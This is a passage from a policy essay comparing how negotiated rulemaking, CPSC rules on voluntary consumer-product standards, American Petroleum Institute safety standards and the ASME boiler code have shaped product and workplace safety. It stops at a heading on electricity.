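Like supporters of a backstop, Caldart and Ashford concluded that negotiation works best when companies already expect that they will have to improve. But if an industry will change its technology only under a severe shock, a committee that needs the industry's consent is unlikely to impose that shock.

The EPA's Common Sense Initiative, an experiment in the 1990s, supports the first part of this. The agency asked companies and other groups to look for cleaner and cheaper regulation, but had no particular rule planned in case they disagreed. Many members of the oil-refining group wanted to discuss leaks from above-ground storage tanks, which the EPA did not regulate, but the industry refused. "You need some sort of stick to get the petroleum industry to talk," said Lois Epstein, who represented an environmental group. The oil and car industries later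 withdrew.

The default rule is a better explanation of why companies agreed than of how much they gave up. Steelmakers faced the firmest threat but still got the weakest limits the law allowed, because the other committee members had little independent evidence of what limits coke ovens could meet. Unions were more effective on formaldehyde, where OSHA's analysis and a court ruling supported their case.

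Agreement didn't ensure quick protection either. The delays in the table run from the committee's agreement to the final rule unless stated otherwise.

| Case | Default if talks failed | Balance of members | Stringency | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodstoves | EPA rule under a court deadline, plus differing state rules | Industry, states, environmental and consumer groups, EPA | Well above existing practice; separate limit for stoves without catalysts | 1.5 years |
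| Coke ovens | Stricter limits set by Congress | Steel companies, unions, states, environmental groups, EPA | Some improvement; weakest limits the law allowed | 1 year |
| Gasoline | EPA rule within limits set by Congress | Refiners, car and additive makers, states, environmental groups, EPA | Cleaner than existing fuel, mainly because of Congress | About 2.5 years |
| Benzene | Old 10 ppm limit; little threat of a new one | Companies and unions, without OSHA | No agreement; OSHA later set 1 ppm alone | 4 years from start of talks |
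| Formaldehyde | Probably 0.5 ppm after a court ruling | Companies and unions, without OSHA | 0.75 ppm, down from 1 | 2 years |
| Butadiene | OSHA proposal of 2 ppm, perhaps tightened | Companies and unions, without OSHA | 1 ppm, but with respirators allowed at peaks | Under 1 year |
| MDA | EPA rule if OSHA did not act | Companies, unions, OSHA | About 25 times below average exposure, at low cost | 5 years |
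| Steel frames | Old OSHA rule | Builders, manufacturers, union, OSHA | Above the old rule, below the general construction rule | Over 6 years from start of talks |
| Cranes | OSHA rule from 1971 | Crane makers and users, unions, insurers, electricity companies, OSHA | Well above the old rule | 6 years; 14 for operator certification |
| Track workers | Railroads' own rules | Railroads, unions, federal agency | New federal duties, probably close to the better railroads' practice | Under 2 years |
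| Truck drivers | Agency rule ordered by Congress | Trucking and bus companies, schools, unions, states, safety groups, agency | Above the old rule, but without the agreed 30 hours | 1.5 years; nearly 7 until drivers had to comply |

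## Consumer products: private standards under two different laws

The negotiating committees dealt with different hazards under different statutes, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most. Consumer products allow a closer comparison. Private bodies such as ASTM and Underwriters Laboratories (UL) write the safety standards for saws, blinds and cribs, and one agency, the CPSC, decides how to act on those standards. But Congress has given the agency one set of instructions for most products and another for infant products.

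### Two tests for a private standard

Most products come under sections 7 and 9 of the Consumer Product Safety Act. Since 1981, section 7 has required the agency to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own if following the standard would "eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury" and the industry is likely to comply substantially. The U.S. Code's *Consumer product safety standards* doesn't specify how large a reduction is adequate.

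If a standard fails either test, the agency can act. In 2025, for example, it drafted a rule for the lithium-ion batteries in electric scooters and similar vehicles, which can catch fire. CPSC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* finds that the private standards have many adequate provisions but need additions, and that the products on sale don't substantially comply with them.

Section 9 also requires the agency to find that the benefits of its rule bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. If the agency begins with an advance notice, an early announcement that it is considering a rule, it must also invite outsiders to propose a new or improved voluntary standard. If the resulting standard passes the two tests, the agency has to drop its own rule. Under a 1990 amendment, it can do so only after the private body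 has given the standard final approval. An industry facing a rule therefore has a good reason to improve its standard, but only to the point where the agency would consider it adequate.

Durable products for children under five, such as cribs, high chairs and strollers, come under section 104 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. Congress passed the Act after a spate of recalls in 2007, particularly of toys and other children's products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*. The agency must assess the voluntary standard for each product in consultation with consumer groups, manufacturers and independent engineers. It must then issue a mandatory standard that is "substantially the same" as the voluntary one, or "more stringent" if it determines that this would further reduce the risk of injury.

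The agency reads the second option as allowed but not required. But Congress also told it to keep revising these standards so that they provide the highest feasible level of safety. Section 104 doesn't require the agency to show that the private standard is inadequate, that the benefits justify the costs, or that it has chosen the least burdensome requirement.

Suppose a private standard for high chairs would prevent 80 of every 100 injuries and a stricter one would prevent 90. Under section 7, if the agency thinks preventing 80 is adequate and manufacturers are following the private standard, it cannot make either standard mandatory. Under section 104, it must make at least the private standard mandatory, and it may choose the stricter one instead.

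Congress also required the agency to start within a year and to issue standards for at least two kinds of product every six months until it had covered them all. Under a U.S. Code provision in force since 2011, a private body's revision of one of these standards becomes law 180 days after the body notifies the agency, unless the agency determines within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. For most other incorporated standards, the old edition stays in force until the agency acts.

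### Table saws

The blade of a table saw sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into the blade by hand. The agency estimated in the Federal Register (2023) that American emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade injuries a year from 2010 to 2021, including roughly 4,000 amputations a year.

In April 2003 Stephen Gass and others associated with SawStop asked the CPSC to require that all table saws detect contact with a finger and react quickly enough to limit the injury. Saws with SawStop's technology have been on sale in the United States since 2004.

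UL's voluntary standard relied on guards instead. From January 2010 it required a new type of removable guard, attached to a metal plate that stops the cut wood from pinching the blade. But users take these guards off to see the cut better or to make certain kinds of cut. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, analysed 299 accidents and found that 35% involved saws with the new guard. In more than half of those accidents, the user had already removed it.

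The agency found no statistically significant trend in injuries between 2010 and 2021, either in total or per saw in use. The standard clearly left a large risk, though the new guards may have helped. Old saws stay in workshops for years, which could hide an improvement, and a study of injuries in 2017 suggested that saws with the new guards might be less dangerous.

UL tried to go further. In 2015 and 2016 it held ballots on proposals to limit how deeply a saw could cut a finger. In the test, a probe representing a finger would approach the blade at one metre per second, and the saw could cut no more than 4 mm into it. UL had found that deeper cuts usually need significant medical attention. CPSC staff supported both proposals, but neither passed. UL then published the test as a recommended practice, which manufacturers could use or ignore.

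In 2017 the agency proposed a similar rule with a limit of 3.5 mm, and issued a revised version in 2023. A finger moving at that speed travels 3.5 mm in 3.5 milliseconds, so a guard alone would not be enough. A laboratory could easily check whether a saw passed. The agency estimated that the rule would prevent or reduce the severity of 49,176 medically treated injuries a year and produce annual net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion.

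In January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing a saw that competed with SawStop's because it infringed two SawStop patents. A manufacturer without a licence therefore had a reason to oppose the stricter standard even if it could afford the equipment, since its customers might have switched to SawStop.

The CPSC withdrew the proposal in September 2025, 22 years after the petition. In the Federal Register (2025), it said only that it no longer intended to issue a final rule and would have to publish a new proposal if it changed its mind. Elsewhere, the CPSC argued that the rule would have mandated a single patented technology and created a monopoly. According to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*, the National Consumers League opposed the withdrawal and put the cost of blade injuries at more than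 $4 billion a year.

The concern about a monopoly was reasonable but had weakened. The proposal specified a depth of cut and let manufacturers choose the method. By 2023 two of the patents had expired, and the saw maker Felder was selling a system that used electromagnets to pull the blade below the table, though only on its most expensive sliding saw. A later compliance date might have solved much of the problem.

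### Portable generators

Portable generators give off carbon monoxide, which can quickly kill people who run one in a garage or too close to a house. From 2004 to 2021, carbon monoxide from these generators killed about 1,330 consumers, an average of 74 a year.

By the end of September 2006 the CPSC had commissioned a prototype engine with cleaner exhaust and arranged for NIST to test generators in a garage attached to a test house. That December it announced that it was considering a rule. ProPublica's *The Trump Administration Is Scuttling a Rule That Would Save People* reports that manufacturers argued that cutting emissions would be too expensive and that they lacked the technology. In November 2016 the commissioners voted 4–1 to propose limits on emissions anyway.

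Two private standards on the hazard followed in 2018. UL's standard limited carbon monoxide emissions and required generators to shut off when the gas built up. The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association's standard required only the shutoff. A CPSC spokesperson quoted in Power Progress' *Portable gen-set makers concerned about proposed CO rulemaking* called the manufacturers' version less effective. In 2022 the agency's staff found that few generators met either standard, so neither could pass the compliance test in section 7.

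CPSC's *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023) proposed requiring both lower emissions and automatic shutoff. The agency estimated that this would prevent 2,148 deaths over 30 years and yield about $7 in benefits for every dollar of cost. But CPSC had still not issued a final rule in 2026. Staff planned to publish more data in May and were considering adopting the two private standards instead. CPSC's *Federal Register Notices*, which covers 20 April to 6 August 2026, lists nothing on generators. In October, with a hurricane approaching, CPSC's *Hurricane Isaias Warning* (2026) urged people to protect their families from carbon monoxide.

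One option on the agency's list is to let manufacturers follow either private standard, which would make the less demanding one the legal minimum. Even that might save many lives, because so few generators have met either standard and the manufacturers have revised theirs since 2018. But this option would give up the emission limits, which also protect people when a shutoff sensor fails.

### Window blinds

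The cords on window blinds can strangle young children. Judge Pan (2023) writes in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* that the CPSC counted at least 209 fatal and near-fatal strangulations among children aged eight or under from 2009 to 2021. The manufacturers' association adopted a voluntary standard in 1996 and later revised it seven times.

Its 2018 revision required "stock" blinds, which factories make before anyone orders them, to be cordless, keep their cords out of reach, or have only a short cord. In November 2022, CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2022) reinforced that requirement by declaring hazardous cords on stock blinds a substantial product hazard. The agency seeks repairs, replacements or refunds for defects in that category.

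The association left made-to-order blinds out of that requirement, so they could still have long cords or loops. These blinds accounted for 44% of unit sales and a larger share of revenue. Manufacturers had to supply a device to hold a loop tight against the wall, but the buyer might never attach it. Several children had been injured even where the device had been attached.

In January 2022 the agency proposed to apply the stock requirements to made-to-order blinds. The same month, the association presented its own revision, which removed free-hanging cords but kept the loops and allowed a retractable cord that could extend 36 inches when pulled. In November the commissioners unanimously chose the stricter text, which limited accessible cords to 8 inches, and gave manufacturers 180 days to comply.

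The association sued, and in September 2023 a federal appeals court struck down the rule, but not because of the agency's duty to rely on adequate private standards. The judges agreed with the agency that the private standard was inadequate, and they allowed the agency to aim to eliminate the risk rather than only reduce it.

The agency lost because of how it had made its case. It didn't publish the incident reports behind its estimate of the benefits. It based its cost estimate on prices for blinds that were nearly all stock, although made-to-order blinds are more expensive. It also defended the 180-day deadline with a comment from one manufacturer, although 401 industry commenters had called that deadline unworkable. Its own staff had recommended one or two years, and expected a delay to reduce safety only slightly because old blinds stay up for years.

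A more careful agency could have avoided all three mistakes. Only the second concerned the cost-benefit finding that section 9 requires and section 104 does not. The duty to disclose important data applies to federal rulemaking generally.

The CPSC has not replaced the rule, and its statement of priorities lists the rule among six existing regulations that the agency may change or withdraw. The association's 2022 revision, which took effect in June 2024, remains the main standard for made-to-order blinds. WCMA's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* claims that the industry's standard has greatly reduced incidents and that companies treat it as mandatory. The Consumer Federation of America, which supported the agency in court, points to the death of a two-year-old in July 2023. That death came before the revision took effect, so it is weak evidence of how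 well the revised standard works.

### Cribs and other nursery products

The agency moved much faster on cribs. In December 2010, 28 months after Congress passed the Improvement Act, it made ASTM's crib standard mandatory with changes of its own. The first version of the rule also applied to child-care centres and places such as hotels, so they had to replace cribs that didn't comply. Since then the agency has adopted ASTM's 2011, 2013 and 2019 editions unchanged, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Full-Size Baby Cribs* (2026).

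The 2025 edition deals with cribs that have mesh or fabric sides, where a baby can get trapped between the mesh and the mattress. These cribs must have a rigid barrier that rises at least 5 inches above the mattress support. If the mesh is outside the barrier, no gap of more than an inch may open between them when a tester pushes the mesh outwards with 20 pounds of force. ASTM approved the text in December 2025, and the agency set it to become law on 1 August 2026.

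This took less than eight months, but the agency received only eight public comments, seven of them from students doing a class assignment. When one student suggested considering the cost to manufacturers, the agency replied that Congress had told it to accept a revision unless it determined that the revision did not improve safety.

That test compares the new edition only with the old one. If ASTM removed a small hazard and ignored a larger one, the revision would still pass. The agency can write something stricter, but it would have to do the work itself. It can also keep requirements it added earlier. In February 2026 it adopted ASTM's new standard for crib mattresses but kept some of its own modifications because dropping them would have reduced safety, according to a NIST record (2026).

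Section 104 has not removed the need for Congress to act. In May 2022 Congress banned padded crib bumpers and infant sleepers that slope by more than 10 degrees.

### When Congress sets the test

For a few products, Congress has taken a middle course by telling a private committee what to achieve. In 1990 it made UL's standard for automatic garage doors mandatory and gave UL until June 1992 to require a second device to stop doors from trapping people. If UL failed, the CPSC had to start its own rulemaking and finish by the end of October. A drywall law that took effect in January 2013 gave the agency two years to limit the sulphur that corrodes metal in homes, unless a named ASTM subcommittee produced a standard that did so first. The U.S. Code then made the private limit legally binding.

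The STURDY Act of December 2022 addressed dressers and similar furniture, which can tip over and crush a child. Congress specified what the tests had to cover, including carpeted floors, open and loaded drawers, and the weight of children up to 60 pounds. An ASTM committee revised its standard to meet those criteria, and the CPSC made it mandatory in 2023. The standard has the same legal status as the agency's other product safety rules.

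These laws have a private committee turn a required result into a workable test, which is probably what it does best. They also require the agency to act if the committee doesn't. But Congress has to pass a new law each time and know enough about the product to specify the result. Congress could describe how a dresser tips over much more easily than it could choose an emission limit for a generator.

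### How much the law explains

| Product | Law | Private standard | Stricter alternative | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table saws | Sections 7 and 9 | Removable guard | Cut of at most 3.5 mm | Agency withdrew its proposal in 2025 |
| Generators | Sections 7 and 9 | Shutoff, with or without emission limits; few complied | Shutoff and emission limits for all | No final rule after 20 years |
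| Stock blinds | Sections 7 and 9 | No long accessible cords | None proposed | Agency treats hazardous cords as a product defect |
| Made-to-order blinds | Sections 7 and 9 | Some long cords and loops allowed | Same limits as stock blinds | Private standard; court struck down the rule in 2023 |
| Cribs | Section 104 | ASTM standard | Agency's additions in 2010 | ASTM's 2025 edition mandatory from August |
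| Dressers | STURDY Act | ASTM standard revised to fit the Act | Congress's own criteria | Mandatory since 2023 |

Even under the same statute, crib rules would be easier to pass than rules for table saws or generators. Congress chose infant products for section 104 at a time of public alarm about children's products. Nobody can blame a baby for using a crib carelessly, whereas an adult hurt by a saw may have removed its guard. Saw makers also faced a competitor's patents, and generator makers would have had to redesign engines.

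Blinds also harm small children, but made-to-order blinds still have no mandatory cord limit in force, so sympathy for the victims can't explain everything. Under the same law, the same association removed long cords from stock blinds but kept some on made-to-order ones. The cost and difficulty of changing a product therefore matter too.

The older law sometimes let the agency go beyond a private standard, as it did in its bunk-bed rules, which took effect in 2000, eight years before section 104 existed. The changes it made to ASTM's crib standard in 2010 might also have survived under section 9, but the agency would have had to justify them at greater length, and no timetable would have forced it to start.

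The best evidence that the law matters comes from 2025 and 2026, when the same leadership ran both systems. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* reports Chairman Feldman's announcement that regulations which imposed unnecessary costs or restricted consumer choice were no longer priorities. The agency dropped its proposals on table saws and off-road vehicles, but in the spring of 2026 it published updated standards for cribs, toddler beds and infant swings. Those updates may have been cheaper and less controversial, but the law also treated inaction differently. If the agency had done nothing, the new crib standard would have become law, while table saws would have stayed as they were.

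The difference between the two laws probably explains more about how quickly standards became mandatory and whether they could be enforced than about how strict they were. If Congress had put table saws under section 104 in 2008, the agency would have had to make UL's guard standard mandatory within a few years. Inspectors could then have acted against any new saw sold without a guard, but users could still have taken the guards off. To require saws that protect fingers even without a guard, the commissioners would have had to go beyond the private standard, as they did with cribs in 2010, and the power tool industry would probably have fought them much harder.

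## Oil, gas and chemical plants

The American Petroleum Institute (API) lobbies for nearly 400 oil and gas companies and also writes standards for wells, refineries and pipelines that companies use around the world. It writes standards on a far larger scale than the trade associations for blinds and generators, which each wrote one or two for their members' products.

The federal regulator of offshore drilling relies heavily on industry standards. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service until 2010 and is now the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) counts 125 industry standards in the offshore regulations and calls them "invaluable" because they save the agency from writing more detailed rules.

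Many engineering standards are specific enough to check. For example, API's specification for steel bolts has three levels, with stricter requirements for manufacturers where a broken bolt would have worse consequences. Another standard sets tests for whether a safety valve will still seal in a well that produces sand.

Making these standards law may change little in practice. In June 2026 BSEE added 23 standards to its regulations and updated 40 others, and it expected no extra cost because the industry was already using them. The rule still lets BSEE act against a company that stops using them.

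BSEE can set stricter requirements than an industry standard does. The American Gas Association's standard covers ultrasonic gas meters with as few as two pairs of sensors, but BSEE requires at least three when the government's royalties depend on the reading.

### A voluntary standard for managing safety

API's Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75) covers how offshore companies manage safety. It calls for procedures to identify hazards, approve changes to equipment, train workers, maintain critical machinery and investigate accidents.

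API's standard began as an alternative to regulation. *API is Compromised Says Deepwater Report*, an article by Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, quotes the official history. In 1991 API asked the regulator to wait, and the regulator joined API's drafting committee. The standard API issued in 1993 left out drilling rigs.

Companies adopted the voluntary standard, RP 75, but its use later declined. BOEMRE's rule *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) reports that companies responsible for 98% of offshore production had a safety management programme in 1998. By 2006 the figure was about 60%. In 2009 only 54% of companies had a programme, and some of those had left out parts of RP 75.

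The backstop view would predict this fall if companies had stopped expecting a compulsory rule. But production may also have shifted towards companies that had never adopted the standard.

In June 2009 the regulator proposed to make four parts of the standard compulsory. Most commenters asked it to keep the whole programme voluntary. API and two other trade groups objected that the change would force companies to rewrite their existing programmes but would not prevent any accidents.

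On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. That October the regulator made all of RP 75 compulsory, for drilling as well as production, and added its own requirements on contractors, record-keeping and the hazards of individual tasks. The regulator could now cite or fine companies that broke the rule and, in serious cases, stop them from operating offshore.

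The rule was a real change for the many companies without a programme. The regulator estimated that a moderately active company without one would spend $365,000 to set it up. It expected the most active companies to spend nothing on this because they all had programmes already. BP, which was drilling the Macondo well, had overtaken Shell as the leading company in the Gulf, so it was presumably among the most active companies. If so, making RP 75 compulsory a few years earlier would probably not have been enough to prevent the blowout.

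### What the Deepwater Horizon Commission found

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national Oil Spill Commission's January 2011 report on the disaster, acknowledged API's long technical experience but concluded that lobbying had compromised API as a writer of drilling safety standards. API regularly resisted rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer, because the rules might cost its members money. An industry representative told the commission that API's standards increasingly represented the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could easily reach. Because the government relied on those standards, their weaknesses also weakened the law.

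This testimony is valuable because it came from inside the industry. But it is one person's description, and the chapter doesn't compare individual API standards with what good companies were doing at the time.

The commission also pointed out that there were no meaningful federal requirements for cementing a well or for the pressure test that shows whether oil and gas can leak into it. Mistakes in both contributed to the disaster. The regulator shares the blame for these gaps, since it could have written its own requirements if API had not provided suitable ones.

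Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, even though many of the same companies operated in both places. The commission took this as evidence that regulation and company culture mattered. The difference in death rates is weaker evidence about blowout risk, because injury figures can be a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. For example, BP reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, despite a deadly refinery explosion during that period.

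The commission recommended a new industry safety institute, modelled partly on the nuclear operators' own inspection body, to supplement government regulation. It wanted the institute kept apart from API because API lobbied for the industry and because it worked by consensus, which made it "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution". Separating the lobbyists from the engineers would deal with the lobbying, but a consensus standards body would still have to satisfy companies that don't want to change.

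API replied that the report did a "great disservice" to the thousands of people in the industry committed to safety, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The industry continued with plans to put its new safety body inside API, as Oil Change International's *Compromised API Set for Key Safety Role* reported. That body, the Center for Offshore Safety, helps companies follow RP 75 and the federal rule. In 2010 companies could still use their own qualified staff for audits, but by 2019 the rule required outside audits every three years, as API (2019) noted when it announced a new edition of RP 75.

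The commission had called RP 75 "a reasonable starting point" and asked for immediate updates. API, the trade association, added more ways of managing risk in its 2019 edition, but BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) shows that the regulator's rules still cited the 2004 edition in July 2025.

### Texas City and the fatigue standard

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and ignited. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot write safety rules, concluded that the unit's operators were probably exhausted. They had been working 12-hour shifts, some of them for 29 days in a row.

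In March 2007 the CSB asked API and the United Steelworkers union to write two standards together, one on fatigue and one on measuring the risk of major accidents. It also wanted government, environmental groups and independent scientists to take part.

The CSB's *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* (2013) found that the fatigue committee, by contrast, typically had one to three union representatives, 15 to 20 industry representatives, and fewer than five other voting members. Industry therefore had at least two-thirds of the votes, twice ANSI's traditional limit for a single interest. CSB staff could reconcile that share with the limit only by counting each company as a separate interest.

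In August 2009 the union withdrew in protest at the imbalance. *Steelworkers, API Part Ways on Refinery Fatigue Standard* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2009) reported that the union and API accused each other of undermining the work. API had advertised the committee publicly and contacted labour groups directly, which was normally enough to meet ANSI's openness requirement. But a union that is free to join may still lack the staff to match 20 companies.

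API issued the standard, RP 755, in April 2010 with ANSI's approval. In its evaluation, the CSB compares the standard's limits with those in the federal rule for nuclear plants.

| | Normal operation | Shutdown for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Some Texas City operators, 2005 | Not reported | 29 days in a row |
| RP 755, 2010 edition | Seven 12-hour shifts in a row | 14 12-hour shifts in a row |
| Federal rule for nuclear plants | 72 hours in any seven days | The same, with three days off in every 15 for operators |

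Following RP 755 would have halved the longest run of shifts at Texas City. But the standard allowed people to work 168 hours in two weeks during a shutdown, while a nuclear operator could normally work no more than 144. It was also most lenient when accidents are most likely. The CSB cited an estimate that 60–75% of major accidents in continuous industrial processes happen outside routine operation, for example when workers restart a unit.

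API's own technical guide gave little support for these limits. Circadian, the consultancy API hired to write it, reported that research had linked working more than five 12-hour days in a row to reduced safety. It also acknowledged that no peer-reviewed study had examined 14 such shifts in a row for workers who commute from home each day.

API argued that refineries could safely allow longer hours because they would have a wider system for managing fatigue, including training and staffing reviews. CSB staff found no evidence that such a system would compensate for the longer hours, and the standard recommended most parts of it without requiring them. Workers did have to tell a supervisor when they were too tired to work safely, but Circadian warned in its guide that people often misjudge their own fatigue.

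The union had suggested requiring refineries to reduce "open shifts", vacancies known at least a week ahead that somebody must work overtime to fill. This requirement would have been much easier to check, because an inspector could count open shifts on a schedule. A rising number would show that a refinery needed more staff. The committee recommended action on open shifts but did not require it.

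CSB staff proposed to classify the response as "Open—Unacceptable Action". API later revised the standard with the union back on the committee and published a second edition in 2019. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) notes that the new edition turned several recommendations into requirements and made it harder to approve the riskiest exceptions. The Board accepted the revised standard in January 2021, nearly 14 years after its original request.

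Insurance Journal's *Petroleum Industry Revises Standard for Reducing Workers’ Fatigue* (2019) describes the revision as an attempt to tighten the limits on consecutive hours and days of work. The Board's summary calls the new limits simpler and more flexible, and does not repeat the research or the comparison with nuclear plants. The Board's decision is therefore better evidence that the committee and the standard's wording improved than that refinery workers got more rest.

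### Measuring the risk of a major accident

The second standard, RP 754, defines what companies should count instead of everyday injuries such as slips and falls. Refineries mostly tracked those injuries, and this helped to hide the danger at Texas City because injury counts are a poor guide to whether a tower is about to overflow. Some of RP 754's indicators record failures, such as a leak of flammable liquid, while others are meant to give warning before anything escapes.

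In October 2022 the CSB classified API's response as an "Acceptable Alternative Action". The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) explains that the standard contained the indicators the Board had asked for, for public reporting and for use within each plant, and that the committee had met ANSI's requirements. But the committee had no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders, and lacked the scientists and experts from other industries that the Board had wanted. API had invited a wide range of people, but membership was voluntary.

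RP 754 was probably easier to write than the fatigue standard because it tells companies how to measure leaks without setting a limit on them. A refinery can comply without hiring anyone to cover extra shifts. Companies still have an interest in how large a leak must be before it counts, so the missing members could have helped here too.

### Pipelines

API's pipeline standard also followed disasters. In 2010 an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, asked API in 2012 to develop a safety management standard for pipelines.

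API set up a working group that included officials from the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), as PHMSA (2025) describes. The group's work led to RP 1173 in 2015. The NTSB decided that API had done more than the board had asked, according to its *Pipeline Safety Management Systems*.

RP 1173 remains voluntary. According to Little and Cook's *Pipeline Safety Management Systems*, an official had warned the industry that it was "one bad accident away" from Congress making such systems compulsory. After an oil spill off Huntington Beach, California, in 2021, the NTSB asked PHMSA only to promote such systems. PHMSA did so in an advisory bulletin in March 2025, which its *NTSB Pipeline Safety Recommendations CY 2024* (2025) counts as carrying out the recommendation. The bulletin encourages companies to use a framework such as RP 1173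 but creates no duty that an inspector could enforce.

Bill Caram, head of the Pipeline Safety Trust, a public-interest group, told Congress in February 2025 that widespread adoption of the standard "still eludes the pipeline industry", as Barlas reports. He wanted Congress to order PHMSA to bring it about. *PSMS Industry Team & API 1173 Updates* (Frazier, 2025) describes the industry's own team for helping companies adopt the standard. Companies can also ask API for an assessment, in which outside experts spend about a week with them, but those that most need one may be the least likely to ask.

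It is harder to say whether RP 1173 has prevented accidents. The NTSB supports it by citing what went wrong in particular ruptures. That evidence shows why better management might help, but not how much the standard has achieved.

Regulators' participation may have improved RP 1173, but it gave companies no additional legal reason to follow the document, and they could gradually stop doing so, as they did with RP 75.

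### Engineering standards and management standards

API's engineering standards seem to have done better than its standards on management and staffing. Engineering standards are easier to check, and even the commission that criticised API's lobbying recognised its expertise. API (2020) lists guidance that it issued after the Macondo disaster, including a new recommended practice on preparing for offshore spills.

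But engineering standards had failures too. The blowout preventer at Macondo, a stack of valves and cutting devices meant to seal the well in an emergency, did not stop the disaster. The National Academies found that both industry and government had trusted blowout preventers too much, despite many earlier warnings. In 2012 API published a new edition of its standard for these devices, and BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016) made it binding as part of a broader rule on well control.

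Whether a standard improves safety probably depends more on the companies' interests than on whether it deals with engineering. An oil company that buys a valve wants it to hold, so it has good reason to argue with the manufacturer about how to test it. But all the oil companies on the committee would save money by weakening a requirement that means hiring more workers or drilling more slowly. If the union has left the committee, there may be nobody with enough votes to stop them.

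The dispute over drilling margins shows how this can happen in engineering too. Drillers pump heavy fluid into a well to hold back oil and gas, but if the fluid is too heavy, it cracks the surrounding rock. The 2016 rule required a margin of half a pound per gallon between the weight of the fluid and the weight that would crack the rock. API (2018) and other industry groups objected to this fixed number and pointed out that BSEE had approved smaller margins for some wells.

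They had a reasonable technical argument, because rock varies from well to well. But a fixed margin is easier to enforce than a case-by-case judgement, and the companies that know the rock best also pay for any delay. The wider rule has changed with each administration. BSEE loosened it in 2019, tightened it in 2023 and is now revising it again, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*.

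## Boilers, power grids and nuclear reactors

Most of the companies on API's fatigue committee stood to save money from a weaker standard. People who favour industry drafting usually cite boilers, power grids and nuclear reactors instead. In those industries, companies had more to fear from one another's mistakes, and outsiders checked their work.

### Boilers

In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, took these figures from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. By the early 1900s, 300 to 400 violent explosions a year were killing 400 to 500 people, according to *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history of California's boiler rules by Cook, a state safety engineer.

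In 1905 a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* recounts that the state then set up a five-man board, which published boiler rules in 1908. Ohio, Michigan and other states wrote their own codes, and manufacturers found it difficult and expensive to satisfy them all.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 to write a single boiler code. According to ASME, the president of a boiler company had proposed it, and a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired it. The first edition, published in 1915, was 114 pages long.

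Like the woodstove makers decades later, boiler makers faced differing state rules, so a single national code could save them money even if it was strict.

California adopted the code from January 1917, after two committees had spent two years on the state's boiler rules. The San Francisco committee included a boiler maker, the Hartford insurance company, Standard Oil as a user of boilers, two unions and the city's public works board. Western manufacturers worried that eastern companies would take over the market, but California's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, and built them 30% more cheaply. Wartime demand may explain much of the increase.

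California's rules were specific enough to enforce. A boiler's safety factor is its bursting pressure divided by the highest pressure at which it may run. The state required a factor of 5 for new boilers. For existing boilers with overlapping seams, which could hide cracks, the factor rose with age from 4.5 to 5.5. If such a boiler would burst at 495 pounds per square inch, its owner could run it at up to 110 pounds in its first ten years but only 90 once it was more than 20 years old.

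Insurers did much of the inspecting. If an insurance company inspected a boiler, the state didn't have to, but the inspector needed a state certificate of competency and had to report within 21 days. The insurer also had to tell the state if it cancelled a policy, so an owner couldn't keep running a boiler after losing its insurance without the state knowing. Like the private inspectors McAllister examined, a boiler insurer depended on its customers for business, but it also had to pay when a boiler exploded, which gave it a reason to be strict.

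Public officials also took part in the system. In 1916 ASME formed a committee only for representatives of states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to, according to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*. In 1919 the chief inspectors of several states and cities founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce the code uniformly. Its first leader summed up its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp".

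Today 49 of the 50 states have adopted parts of the code. ASME calls its safety record outstanding, but the statistics are less conclusive. Sources disagree even on how many explosions there were before the code. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* puts the number in 1880 at 159, 11 fewer than Hartford did. Hartford's 1920 statistics show about six dangerous defects per 100 internal inspections, compared with 16 per 100 for 1866 to 1920 as a whole. That is a large improvement, but the figures cover only boilers that Hartford inspected, and much of the improvement may have come before the code.

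The code could also serve its drafters' commercial interests. In the early 1980s ASME lost a Supreme Court case over volunteers whose interpretation of the code blatantly harmed competition, and the affair cost it $9.5 million.

### Electricity before and after 2005

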